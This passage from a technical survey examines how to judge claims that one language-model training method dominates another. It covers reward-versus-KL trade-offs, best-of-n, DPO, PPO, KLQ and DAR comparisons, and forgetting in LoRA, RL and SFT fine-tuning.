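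### A reporting procedure

A team that wants to claim functional dominance could proceed as follows.

1. Before training, write down the starting model, the task, the side measure, the range of performance levels and the reason for that range. State any tolerance for near-ties.
2. Give both methods the same search budget and say how it was counted. Keep a list of every setting tried, including the failures.
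3. Choose the settings, and the rule for picking checkpoints, on a selection set of questions. Use these early runs to estimate how much the results vary between seeds.
4. Choose the comparison levels so that each staggered gap is likely to exceed its margin, and work out how many seeds that requires. Fix both.
5. Train both methods again at the chosen settings with new seeds, the same ones for each method. With three settings per sweep and seven seeds, this takes 21 runs per method, or seven if each run's checkpoints can trace the whole curve.
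6. Test the models on questions that played no part in the selection. Draw one curve per seed and record the levels that each seed fails to reach.
7. Make the staggered comparisons. If all of them pass, report dominance over the stated range, for this starting model and task. If any fails, report the result as undecided and show a simultaneous band, from which readers can see where either method leads.
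8. Publish every operating point with its seed and settings, along with the half-attained frontier for each method, so that other people can check a different range or apply their own requirements.

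## Reward against distance from the starting model

Many published claims of dominance are based on plots of average reward against KL divergence from the reference model. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives the highest average reward any method can reach at each KL divergence. Computing this limit helps show whether a method lost because of its objective or because training did not fully optimise that objective.

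### The best attainable curve

Let π* be the exact solution for a given β, which reweights the reference model by exp(r/β). To compare it with any other policy π, we can take logarithms of its formula and rearrange:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

Averaging over π's own answers turns the two log-ratios into KL divergences. The same equation holds for π* itself, except that the first term on the right is then zero. Subtracting one averaged equation from the other gives

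$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[r]+\beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

The last term never adds to the reward, because a KL divergence is never negative. If π is no further from the reference model than π* is, the term in square brackets doesn't add anything either, so π can't earn more than π*. Each value of β therefore gives one point on the best attainable curve. Lowering β moves that point along the curve, from the reference model towards a policy that gives only the highest-reward answers. The argument also works for averages over many prompts, provided β is the same for all of them.

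The equation also implies that, at the point on the curve for a given β, one more nat (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural) raises the reward by at most β. Since β falls as the divergence grows, each further nat adds less reward than the one before.

This limit applies only to the reward in the formula. If that reward is a proxy, the exact solution can have lower true quality than the reference model, as in the earlier example with three possible answers. Reweighting by true quality gives the limit for true quality, but developers can't measure true quality outside controlled experiments.

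### Where best-of-n sampling lies

When answers are simply right or wrong, we can calculate the limit from the reference model's success rate alone. Suppose that it answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Reweighting multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so only the balance between right and wrong changes. If the success rate rises to q, the KL divergence is

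$$q\ln\frac{q}{0.2}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.8}$$

Best-of-3 sampling with a perfect checker fails only when all three answers are wrong, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so it succeeds 48.8% of the time. When more than one answer is right, it picks among them at random, which keeps their relative probabilities the same. Best-of-3 is therefore identical to the reweighted policy with β of about 0.75. Its KL divergence is about 0.207 nats, and no method can succeed more often without moving further from the reference model.

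*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a common formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling:

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 3 it gives 0.432 nats, about twice the true value. At 0.432 nats the best attainable success rate is 62.7%, so an evaluator who trusted the formula would plot best-of-3 about 14 points below the best curve. Another method could then appear to dominate it when in fact no method can. The error remains at other values of n:

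| n | Success rate | True KL divergence | KL divergence from the formula | Best attainable success rate at the formula's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.0% | 0.069 | 0.193 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 0.207 | 0.432 | 62.7% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 1.120 | 1.403 | 96.4% |
| 64 | over 99.99% | 1.609 | 3.175 | 100% |

The formula keeps growing with n, but the true value never exceeds ln 5 (about 1.609), because a policy that always answers correctly has moved all its probability onto answers that made up a fifth of the original distribution.

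The formula gives an upper bound, as a short argument shows. Lay the possible answers along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest reward to highest, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. Answers with equal rewards share one stretch. Drawing an answer then amounts to drawing a random point on the line, and best-of-n sampling keeps the rightmost of n points. That point has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹ at position u, and the average of ln u under this density is −1/n. Its KL divergence from a uniformly random point is therefore

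$$\ln n+(n-1)\cdot\Big(-\frac1n\Big)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

But a user sees only which stretch the point fell in, not its exact position. Discarding information can't increase a KL divergence, so the true divergence for the answers is at most the value the formula gives.

The bound is nearly exact when every stretch is much shorter than 1/n. This condition is plausible for long free-form answers that a reward model scores to many decimal places, since answers almost never tie. The condition fails badly for maths or code with a pass-or-fail reward, which is now a common setting for reward training.

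Even with the correct KL divergence, best-of-n sampling can fall slightly below the best curve when the questions differ in difficulty. Best-of-3 multiplies the odds of success by 3.8 on a question with a base success rate of 20%, and by 7 on one with a base rate of 50%. Each point on the best curve has a single β, so the odds are multiplied by the same factor on both questions. If the two questions are equally common, best-of-3 succeeds 68.2% of the time on average, while the best attainable rate at the same average KL divergence is 68.6%.

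### Best-of-n against PPO

The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compare best-of-n sampling with PPO. The gold-standard reward model has 6 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models have between 3 million and 3 billion. Under both methods, the gold score rises at first and then falls as the KL divergence grows. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the gold scores:

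$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a_1-b_1 d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a_2-b_2\ln d)$$

The constants depend on factors such as the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. The researchers chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then confirmed it at values up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Best-of-n sampling chooses among the reference model's own answers, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Without a penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, since each step starts from the policy produced by the last. PPO still reached a higher peak gold score, so neither method dominated over the full range. Best-of-n sampling was better when little KL divergence was available, and PPO was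 better when the highest gold score mattered most.

The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score instead of KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling still has the higher gold score at low proxy scores, but PPO overtakes it at higher ones. The gold scores are the same in both plots, so much of the apparent difference in efficiency came from measuring the methods by KL divergence. The researchers conclude that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare how much two methods have optimised.

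Both axes also omit the computation needed to answer each request. Best-of-1,000 stays within 6 nats of the reference model, but it generates a thousand answers per request, while a model trained with PPO generates one. PPO would have a large advantage if the horizontal axis showed computation per request.

The choice of vertical axis also matters. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score there. PPO with the penalty would therefore appear to have the better trade-off curve if only the proxy score were plotted, but on the gold score the penalty did no more than stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings.

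### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, made one of the clearest claims of dominance when they concluded that its trade-off "strictly dominates PPO". They trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so they could plot true reward against KL divergence. They did 22 training runs across all methods, including runs at four values of β for DPO and four KL targets for PPO, and tested each model every 100 steps.

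DPO and PPO aim at the same objective, so reward and KL divergence are the right quantities for judging how well each method achieves it. The sweep also varied how far the models could move, rather than comparing two end points. But it varied the seed only for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so it doesn't show how much the DPO and PPO curves vary by chance. Both methods start from the same reference model at zero KL divergence, so the lead can't be strict over the full range.

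DPO also beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the true reward. If that version had reached the optimum of its objective, it would have been on the best attainable curve, and DPO could at most have matched it. Its curve was lower, so PPO's training must have stopped short of the optimum, even after Rafailov and colleagues had tuned one of their two implementations further. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on this task, but it provides little evidence about what a better-tuned PPO could achieve.

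The harder tasks had no known formula for the true reward, so "Direct Preference Optimization" compared win rates instead. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, each at its best temperature. People shown both models' summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time. These results favour DPO, but they don't account for KL divergence, so they don't show that DPO dominates PPO on summarisation.

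Later results are less favourable to the original form of DPO. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-7B on three tasks with three seeds. They included both ordinary DPO and an online version, which generates new answers during training. The table gives the share of comparisons with the starting model that each method's best checkpoint won, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

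| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed data | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% |

PPO beat ordinary DPO by about five points on two tasks and roughly matched it on the third. Online DPO had the highest win rate on all three, though its lead over PPO on harmlessness was about the size of the variation between seeds. PPO may again have been at a disadvantage, because He and colleagues found it sensitive to hyperparameters and gave it a value function much smaller than the policy. Online DPO also made five passes through the prompts, while PPO made one or two. The table therefore doesn't establish a general ranking, but it does show that the dominance in the film-review experiment doesn't carry over reliably to larger models and other tasks.

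### Online against offline training

If online DPO does better than ordinary DPO, the source of the training answers may matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared-error loss, and changed only where the answers came from. The offline version learned from a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online version, the current model generated pairs of answers and a preference model chose the better one. The preference model was trained on the same fixed set, so neither version had extra human judgements.

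The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, and task performance was the win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. As in the comparison of PPO with best-of-n sampling, performance rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Online training reached a higher peak on all four tasks, with a wide margin on summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two.

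The search favoured the method that lost. Tang and colleagues used one fixed group of settings for online training, but for offline training they varied the learning rate, the strength of the penalty and the number of steps, then pooled the results. The online method's lead is therefore unlikely to come from tuning. (The fixed settings weren't arbitrary, however, since they came partly from earlier work that had tuned them extensively for summarisation.)

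Tang and colleagues call online training a "pareto improvement", which would mean dominance at every KL divergence. Elsewhere they write that it "generally" does better at the same KL divergence, which allows for exceptions. They also report a statistically significant gap across the four tasks combined, but the curves could still cross on one of them, so this doesn't establish dominance on each task. The points' horizontal positions are also inexact, because Tang and colleagues estimated KL divergence from one answer to each of 256 prompts.

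Follow-up experiments make it more likely that online generation itself caused the lead. Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline model on them. This model did little better than ordinary offline training on most of the tasks, though it came much closer to the online result on the chat data. Training offline on pairs from the final, high-performing online model didn't close the gap either. In the online run, each batch of answers came from a model close to the one that learned from it, and this order seems to have mattered.

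The comparison leaves out the amount of computing used, by design, and treats KL divergence as the budget. Online training has to generate answers throughout and also needs a preference model. A developer with a fixed amount of computing might therefore get more from offline training, even if online training dominates on the KL plot.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* claims that ABC, a small change to PPO, achieves higher reward than ordinary PPO at "almost all" KL values. Ordinary PPO receives the reward model's score only at the end of an answer, whereas ABC divides it among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention to each. The paper proves that any policy optimal for the divided reward is also optimal for the original one. ABC therefore doesn't raise the maximum possible reward, and any lead must come from faster or more reliable training.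 In film reviews, average reward during training was 8.32 with ABC and 7.21 without it, and the 95% intervals were far apart. In summarisation, the averages were 9.18 and 9.03, with overlapping intervals. These comparisons use the same reward as training, so a higher curve may partly reflect better exploitation of the reward model.

### KLQ: a difference within the noise

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, expected their method, KLQ, to give a different trade-off from PPO because it builds the KL penalty into the quantity the model learns. KLQ trains the model to predict the total reward, minus the penalty, that will follow each choice of token. The prediction contains the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for that token to the reference model's, so correcting the prediction also changes the policy. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain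 conditions, KLQ's updates match those of a modified version of PPO.

Brown and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on summarisation and dialogue, varied the strength of the penalty, and plotted each final model's reward and KL divergence on held-out prompts. The two methods performed very similarly. Neither smoothed curve rose steadily, and Brown and colleagues attributed the differences mostly to noise. Some plotted points probably reflect luck in a particular run, and they didn't have the computing resources for many repeats. They don't claim that either method dominates. Under the rules for noisy curves set out earlier, the comparison is undecided, which doesn't mean that the methods are equally good.

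When another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared the two methods' answers, it preferred KLQ's at every penalty strength on both tasks. However, the comparison used only 32 prompts per task, and the plotted intervals show only 80% confidence. Every penalty strength was tested on the same prompts, so an unusual set could have favoured KLQ each time. If the preference is real, two methods can have the same reward and KL divergence while one writes better answers, because neither measure fully captures quality.

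### DAR: two distances on one axis

He and colleagues do claim dominance for their own method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR). They argue that PPO's KL penalty and its clipping increasingly conflict as the current model moves away from the start. DAR replaces both with a single weighted penalty:

$$\beta\Big(\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

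Here π₀ is the starting model and π_t is the current model, which generates the latest batch of answers. The penalty has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a single reference distribution proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α). This reference improves as π_t improves, so the model can move far from π₀ through many small steps.

He and colleagues compared DAR with PPO, GRPO and RLOO (another online method without a value function) by varying β and plotting reward against KL regularisation. They report that DAR "consistently dominates the Pareto frontier across all datasets". But for DAR they plotted the interpolated KL divergence with α = 0.1, so distance from the starting model has a weight of only 0.1. The other methods' penalties refer to the fixed starting model, so their KL divergence is not interpolated.

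These distances aren't comparable. Suppose a model is 20 nats from the starting model and 0.1 nats from the model that generated the last batch. On the measure used for the other methods, its distance is 20. The weighted sum for DAR is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 2.1, and the distance to the single combined reference would be no higher. So the same model, with the same reward, could appear at 20 if it came from GRPO and at about 2 if it came from DAR.

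The problem is clearest at α = 0, where the plotted distance would include only the last step and could stay near zero however far the model had drifted. When He and colleagues tested this setting, the model exploited the reward with needlessly long answers, 8% of which never reached a proper end. On an interpolated axis, that model would still seem close to its reference.

DAR may still be a better method. Its win rate averaged 92.4% over the three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO, the strongest of the other online reward-training methods, and these figures don't depend on the horizontal axis. Most of the lead came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3% of comparisons and GRPO 83.0%. On harmlessness, the difference between the two was within the variation between seeds. These win rates support a claim that DAR performs better on some tasks. To support a claim that it earns more reward at every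 distance from the starting model, He and colleagues would need to replot its models by their ordinary KL divergence from π₀. They would also need repeated runs, because the plotted lines are fitted parabolas rather than trade-off curves and the sweep for DAR covered only four values of β.

### How much the axis decides

Rescaling an axis can't change which method dominates, but switching from KL divergence per answer to KL divergence per token can put the models in a different order. Suppose two models earn the same reward. One writes 100-token answers with an average KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token, or 5 nats per answer. The other writes 200-token answers with 0.03 nats per token, or 6 nats per answer. The first model is closer to the reference model per answer but further from it per token. Reward training often makes answers longer, so papers need to state which measure they plot.

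Replacing KL divergence with proxy score, the amount of compute used or a test of behaviour can change the ranking even more, because these measure different things. Anyone who claims that one method dominates another therefore has to name both axes, and the claim is a reason to choose that method only for people who care about those two quantities.

Only a very low KL divergence guarantees users that the model still behaves much as before. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any event can't change by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. At 0.02 nats, the frequency of any kind of answer can change by at most 10 percentage points. At 3 nats, the lowest target in Rafailov and colleagues' PPO runs, the limit is 122 points, which doesn't rule out any change.

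A small average KL divergence can also hide a serious change. Suppose the reference model gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of request once in a million times, and the trained model gives it every time. The KL divergence on those requests is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If one request in a thousand is of this kind, and nothing else changes, the average is only 0.014 nats. A model can also lose much of its variety with little divergence. If it drops half of its usual answers, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the KL divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

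A large KL divergence from the reference model can be harmless. Suppose a model starts every answer with a polite phrase that the reference model used 1% of the time, then continues as the reference model would after that phrase. Its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A method that avoided this habit would look better on the plot, though most users would hardly notice the difference.

Low KL divergence is still useful during training, because it keeps the policy near the answers that the reward model can score accurately. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A developer who stays with one method and one reward model could use such a pattern to decide when to stop training. It doesn't transfer between PPO and best-of-n sampling, because they need very different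 amounts of KL divergence for the same gain in reward. For comparing methods, KL divergence is best treated as a proxy for harm, useful to the extent that it predicts the loss of something users value, such as earlier abilities.

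## New-task performance against retained abilities

KL divergence gives only a rough idea of which abilities a model has lost, but researchers can test for them directly. They train a model on a new task and compare its scores on that task and on older tests before and after training. Two papers that did this concluded that reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than SFT at similar new-task performance. Joshi and colleagues then found that SFT causes far less forgetting than these comparisons suggested if developers also consider retention when choosing its settings.

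### Learning less or forgetting less

A method may forget less only because it has learned less. Its result is then another point on the same trade-off curve, which the older method might also have reached with less training. To be better, the new method has to retain more of the model's earlier abilities at each level of new-task performance, which raises the whole curve.

A comparison of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with full fine-tuning shows the difference. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them:

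$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\gamma AB$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scale. The rank r determines how much W can change during training. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training at rank 16 adjusts 0.8% as many numbers as full fine-tuning, and training at rank 256 adjusts 12.5%.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the open model Llama-2-7B on code and on maths. They measured retention by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the model trained with full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and averaged 54.5% on the retention tests. The model trained with rank-256 LoRA solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7%. Each model did better on one measure, so comparing the two doesn't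 establish whether LoRA has a better trade-off curve or just stopped earlier on the same one.

In an earlier version of their paper, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Does LoRA Fine-Tuning Help AI Models Forget Less?* (2025), Biderman and colleagues wrote that LoRA and full fine-tuning "seem to occupy the same Pareto curve", apart from some cases where LoRA did better. In their revised version, the method with the better curve depended on the training data. When they trained on programming questions with answers, both methods solved about 50% of the test problems at their best, but LoRA forgot less. When they trained on mathematical web pages, both methods retained about 61%, but full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while LoRA's best score was 20.3%. Raising LoRA's rank mostly moved models along a curve, since they learned more and forgot more.

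The ranking also depends on other settings. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) varied the optimiser, the rule that turns each training signal into a change of weights. Full fine-tuning had a better trade-off than LoRA when it used the same optimiser as pretraining. Testing only other optimisers would have placed the curve for full fine-tuning too low.

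### The case for reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with RL on four tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For RL on the language models, they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT on maths and chemistry, they collected correct worked answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. To measure retention, they tested the language models on six benchmarks covering common sense, factual accuracy, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and tested the robot on an older skill, opening and closing drawers.

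The comparison covers whole hyperparameter sweeps rather than one final model from each method. For the language tasks, the listed settings allow 80 combinations for SFT but only ten for RL. SFT therefore had more chances to find a good setting, which makes RL's lead harder to attribute to tuning.

To draw each curve, they kept the models within two points of the Pareto frontier and fitted an exponential function to them. The fitted line differs from the trade-off curve defined earlier. It can run below the best models because it is also fitted to dominated ones, and its smooth shape can't show a sudden drop. They treated both methods the same way, so these differences matter most where the gap between the methods is small.

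The earlier abilities of models trained with RL hardly changed as new-task accuracy rose. The gap between RL and SFT was widest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of these abilities at lower new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as accuracy approached its maximum. The case that RL is strictly better is therefore strongest at high new-task accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off.

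### Does KL divergence explain the difference?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this by KL divergence, averaged over the starting model's answers rather than the trained model's. If forgetting depended only on this divergence, then of two methods with the same new-task performance, the one with less divergence would always retain more, and researchers could rank the methods without testing older abilities.

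They also tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in an image classifier small enough to allow about 500 runs and checkpoints per method. The new task was to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, and the older skill was recognising items of clothing. A quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting across both SFT and RL, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

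The digit task also shows why two perfect classifiers can differ in KL divergence. Suppose that for an even digit the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. The closest classifier that is always right raises each even label to 0.20 and lowers each odd label to 0. Its KL divergence from the starting network, in the direction used earlier, is about 0.11 nats. A network that always answers "0" to even digits is also always right, but its divergence is 1.71 nats.

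SFT moves the network towards whatever labels it is given, and Shenfeld and colleagues gave it the label "0" for every even digit. RL samples labels from the network and reinforces those that are right, so "0" and "4" earn the same reward for an even digit. For a simpler class of models than neural networks, they prove that this process converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy.

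Shenfeld and colleagues then gave SFT labels drawn from the closest correct distribution, which they call the oracle. With these labels, SFT retained more than RL and had the best trade-off in the experiment. SFT also matched RL's trade-off when it learned from the answers of a model already trained with RL. SFT's curve therefore depends on which answers it imitates, and the original comparison shows only that RL had a better curve than SFT trained on the answers supplied in that comparison. That result still matters in practice, because developers rarely know the oracle distribution for a language task, and to imitate an RL-trained model they first have to train one.

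Later evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting in general is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) finds that more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation is based on only six models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. As KL divergence grew, models trained with evolution strategies lost earlier abilities, but GRPO models stayed stable over a wide range of values.

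In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared RL and SFT on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. They identified the model's circuit, the set of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that mattered most for answering. RL preserved about 68% of the 297 heads in the original model's circuit, and SFT preserved about 52%. The RL model also retained more of its earlier abilities, although its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model than the SFT model's did.

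This result suggests that similar outputs don't guarantee similar internal workings, but it isn't a clean test of the explanation in *RL's Razor*. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measure KL on the retention tests, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on prompts from the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started their RL run from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. With one small model, they can't show whether preserving the circuit caused the better retention or merely accompanied it.

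### On-policy answers as the cause

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL, using four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, as well as on competition maths and two safety tests.

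One study compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT, one on correct answers from a larger Llama model and the other on correct answers that the starting model had generated before training. When SFT on the model's own answers reached a gain similar to GRPO's, the model lost much more of its other abilities than it did with GRPO. SFT on the larger model's answers sometimes improved IFEval performance more than GRPO did, but it caused even more forgetting.

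The main comparison used only one run per method in each setting, lasting two epochs (passes through the data), so it didn't trace full curves. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of epochs in a small check of SFT on the model's own answers. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same new-task performance, even after ten epochs.

Further experiments suggest that RL's advantage comes from on-policy answers. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. SFT forgot much less when the current model generated new training answers at the start of every epoch. *RL's Razor* reports that, in a similar test on chemistry questions, an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an off-policy method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like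 SFT.

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the direction of KL divergence that each method minimises. SFT minimises the divergence from the target distribution to the model, which penalises the model for giving little probability to answers in the data. RL with a KL penalty minimises the divergence from the model to its optimal policy, which penalises the model for giving answers that this policy rarely gives. They simulated both objectives, using bell curves to represent old and new knowledge. A model with a single bell curve had to move away from the old knowledge to learn the new, and its overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.64 under SFT's objective and 0.70 under RL's. With two bell curves, one could stay in place while the other moved. The overlap then fell by 0.12 under SFT's objective, but the old knowledge stayed almost intact under RL's.

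*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. If SFT trains only on new data, its best solution gives the old behaviour zero probability. If a fraction λ of the training data is old, the best solution gives the old behaviour a share λ. RL's updates barely disturb the old behaviour when it is well separated from the new. But this RL objective explicitly includes the old behaviour in its target, while SFT's data include it only if someone adds it. The result therefore fits RL with a KL penalty better than it fits the experiments in which RL-trained models retained their abilities without one.

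### Retuning SFT

Joshi and colleagues tested ordinary SFT in the settings used by *Retaining by Doing* and by the paper that introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that learns from demonstrations. They changed only SFT's learning rate and batch size, the number of examples used for each update. Each reported score is an average over three seeds.

In the tool-use task from the SDFT paper, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.2% before training. SFT with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64 raised this to 67.4%, but the model's average on earlier abilities fell from 65.0% to 54.3%. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, the model reached 66.3% on the task and its average on earlier abilities fell only to 63.5%. This is the trade mentioned earlier, 1.03 points on the new task for 9.27 on earlier abilities. The test has only 97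 examples, so 1.03 points is an average of one question per seed. Joshi and colleagues also used the test to select the settings, which could exaggerate the new-task scores but can hardly explain a nine-point difference on other benchmarks.

For *Retaining by Doing*, they reran SFT at the learning rates in the original training script, then at settings that retained more. They compared both with GRPO. In the table, the first number in each cell is the gain on the new task and the second is the average change on the other tests, both in percentage points:

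| Llama model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| 8B, instructions (IFEval) | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| 1B, general knowledge (MMLU) | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| 1B, instructions (IFEval) | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

In the first row, retuned SFT matches GRPO's average gain with no loss of earlier abilities. But GRPO's gain varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The formula used earlier for comparing averages gives a margin of error of almost five points, so the data don't establish that the gains are equal. SFT's lead in retention is much larger than its margin of error.

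The other rows are less favourable to SFT. With the 1B model on general knowledge, GRPO is clearly better on both measures. With the 8B model on instructions, GRPO gains about three points more than retuned SFT at nearly equal retention. In the last row, SFT gains three points more than GRPO but forgets almost four points more.

The smaller batch size may explain why Chen and colleagues had less success when they checked a lower learning rate. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gives eight times as many updates per epoch, so many small steps can add up to a large gain. Their check also differed in using the model's own answers. In separate tests on chemistry questions, Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch at a low learning rate didn't fully recover the gains from higher rates.

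### Two rules for choosing settings

Developers usually choose settings by new-task performance, which can favour a model that has forgotten a great deal. Joshi and colleagues propose two other rules. Let Δ_L be the gain on the new task and Δ_R the change in average score on earlier abilities, which is negative if the model forgets. The first rule picks the settings with the highest sum:

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\big[\Delta_L(\lambda)+\Delta_R(\lambda)\big]$$

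The second uses the forgetting budget described earlier, here written ε:

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\Delta_L(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\Delta_R(\lambda)\le\varepsilon$$

The first rule counts a point on each measure as equally valuable. That is only one of many possible ways to weight them, so the rule can't establish dominance. The second rule gives a single point on the trade-off curve, and repeating it for many budgets would trace the curve.

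On chemistry questions, choosing SFT's settings by new-task performance instead of by the sum increased the new-task gain by 2.2 points and the forgetting of earlier abilities by 7.1 points. On questions from the American bar exam, choosing SDFT's settings the same way increased the gain by 0.1 points and forgetting by 3.1 points.

The rules require tests of earlier abilities, which take time to run. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training run, but neither the distance the weights had moved nor the training loss distinguished the damaging settings. They could use fewer tests, however, because three of their nine groups of benchmarks led to the same choices as all nine on the tasks they tried. For SFT, a search that tested four settings instead of 21 found the best sum on two tasks and came within 2.7 points of it on the third.

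### Gradual losses and sharp thresholds

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, give independent evidence that the learning rate changes SFT's curve. They trained four models with about a billion parameters each and found that, at the same training loss, those trained at higher rates scored lower on tests of general ability. Training loss isn't a held-out score, but matching it rules out the simple explanation that the lower-rate runs kept more general ability because they had learned less of the training data.

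They trace the effect to individual updates. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles how far it moves the model's internal representations, but less than doubles the reduction in loss. A model that reaches a given loss in large steps has therefore moved further than one that took small steps. The learning rate can raise or lower retention at a given level of learning, as well as move a model along the trade-off curve.

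*Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning* describes two patterns across the models and methods it tests. In one, forgetting increases gradually as the model learns more. Rewriting the model's weights in an equivalent form that is less sensitive to changes can improve this trade-off. In the other, small changes to the training settings take a model from learning without forgetting to severe forgetting, with no improvement on the new task. After this sudden shift, established methods for preventing forgetting make little difference.

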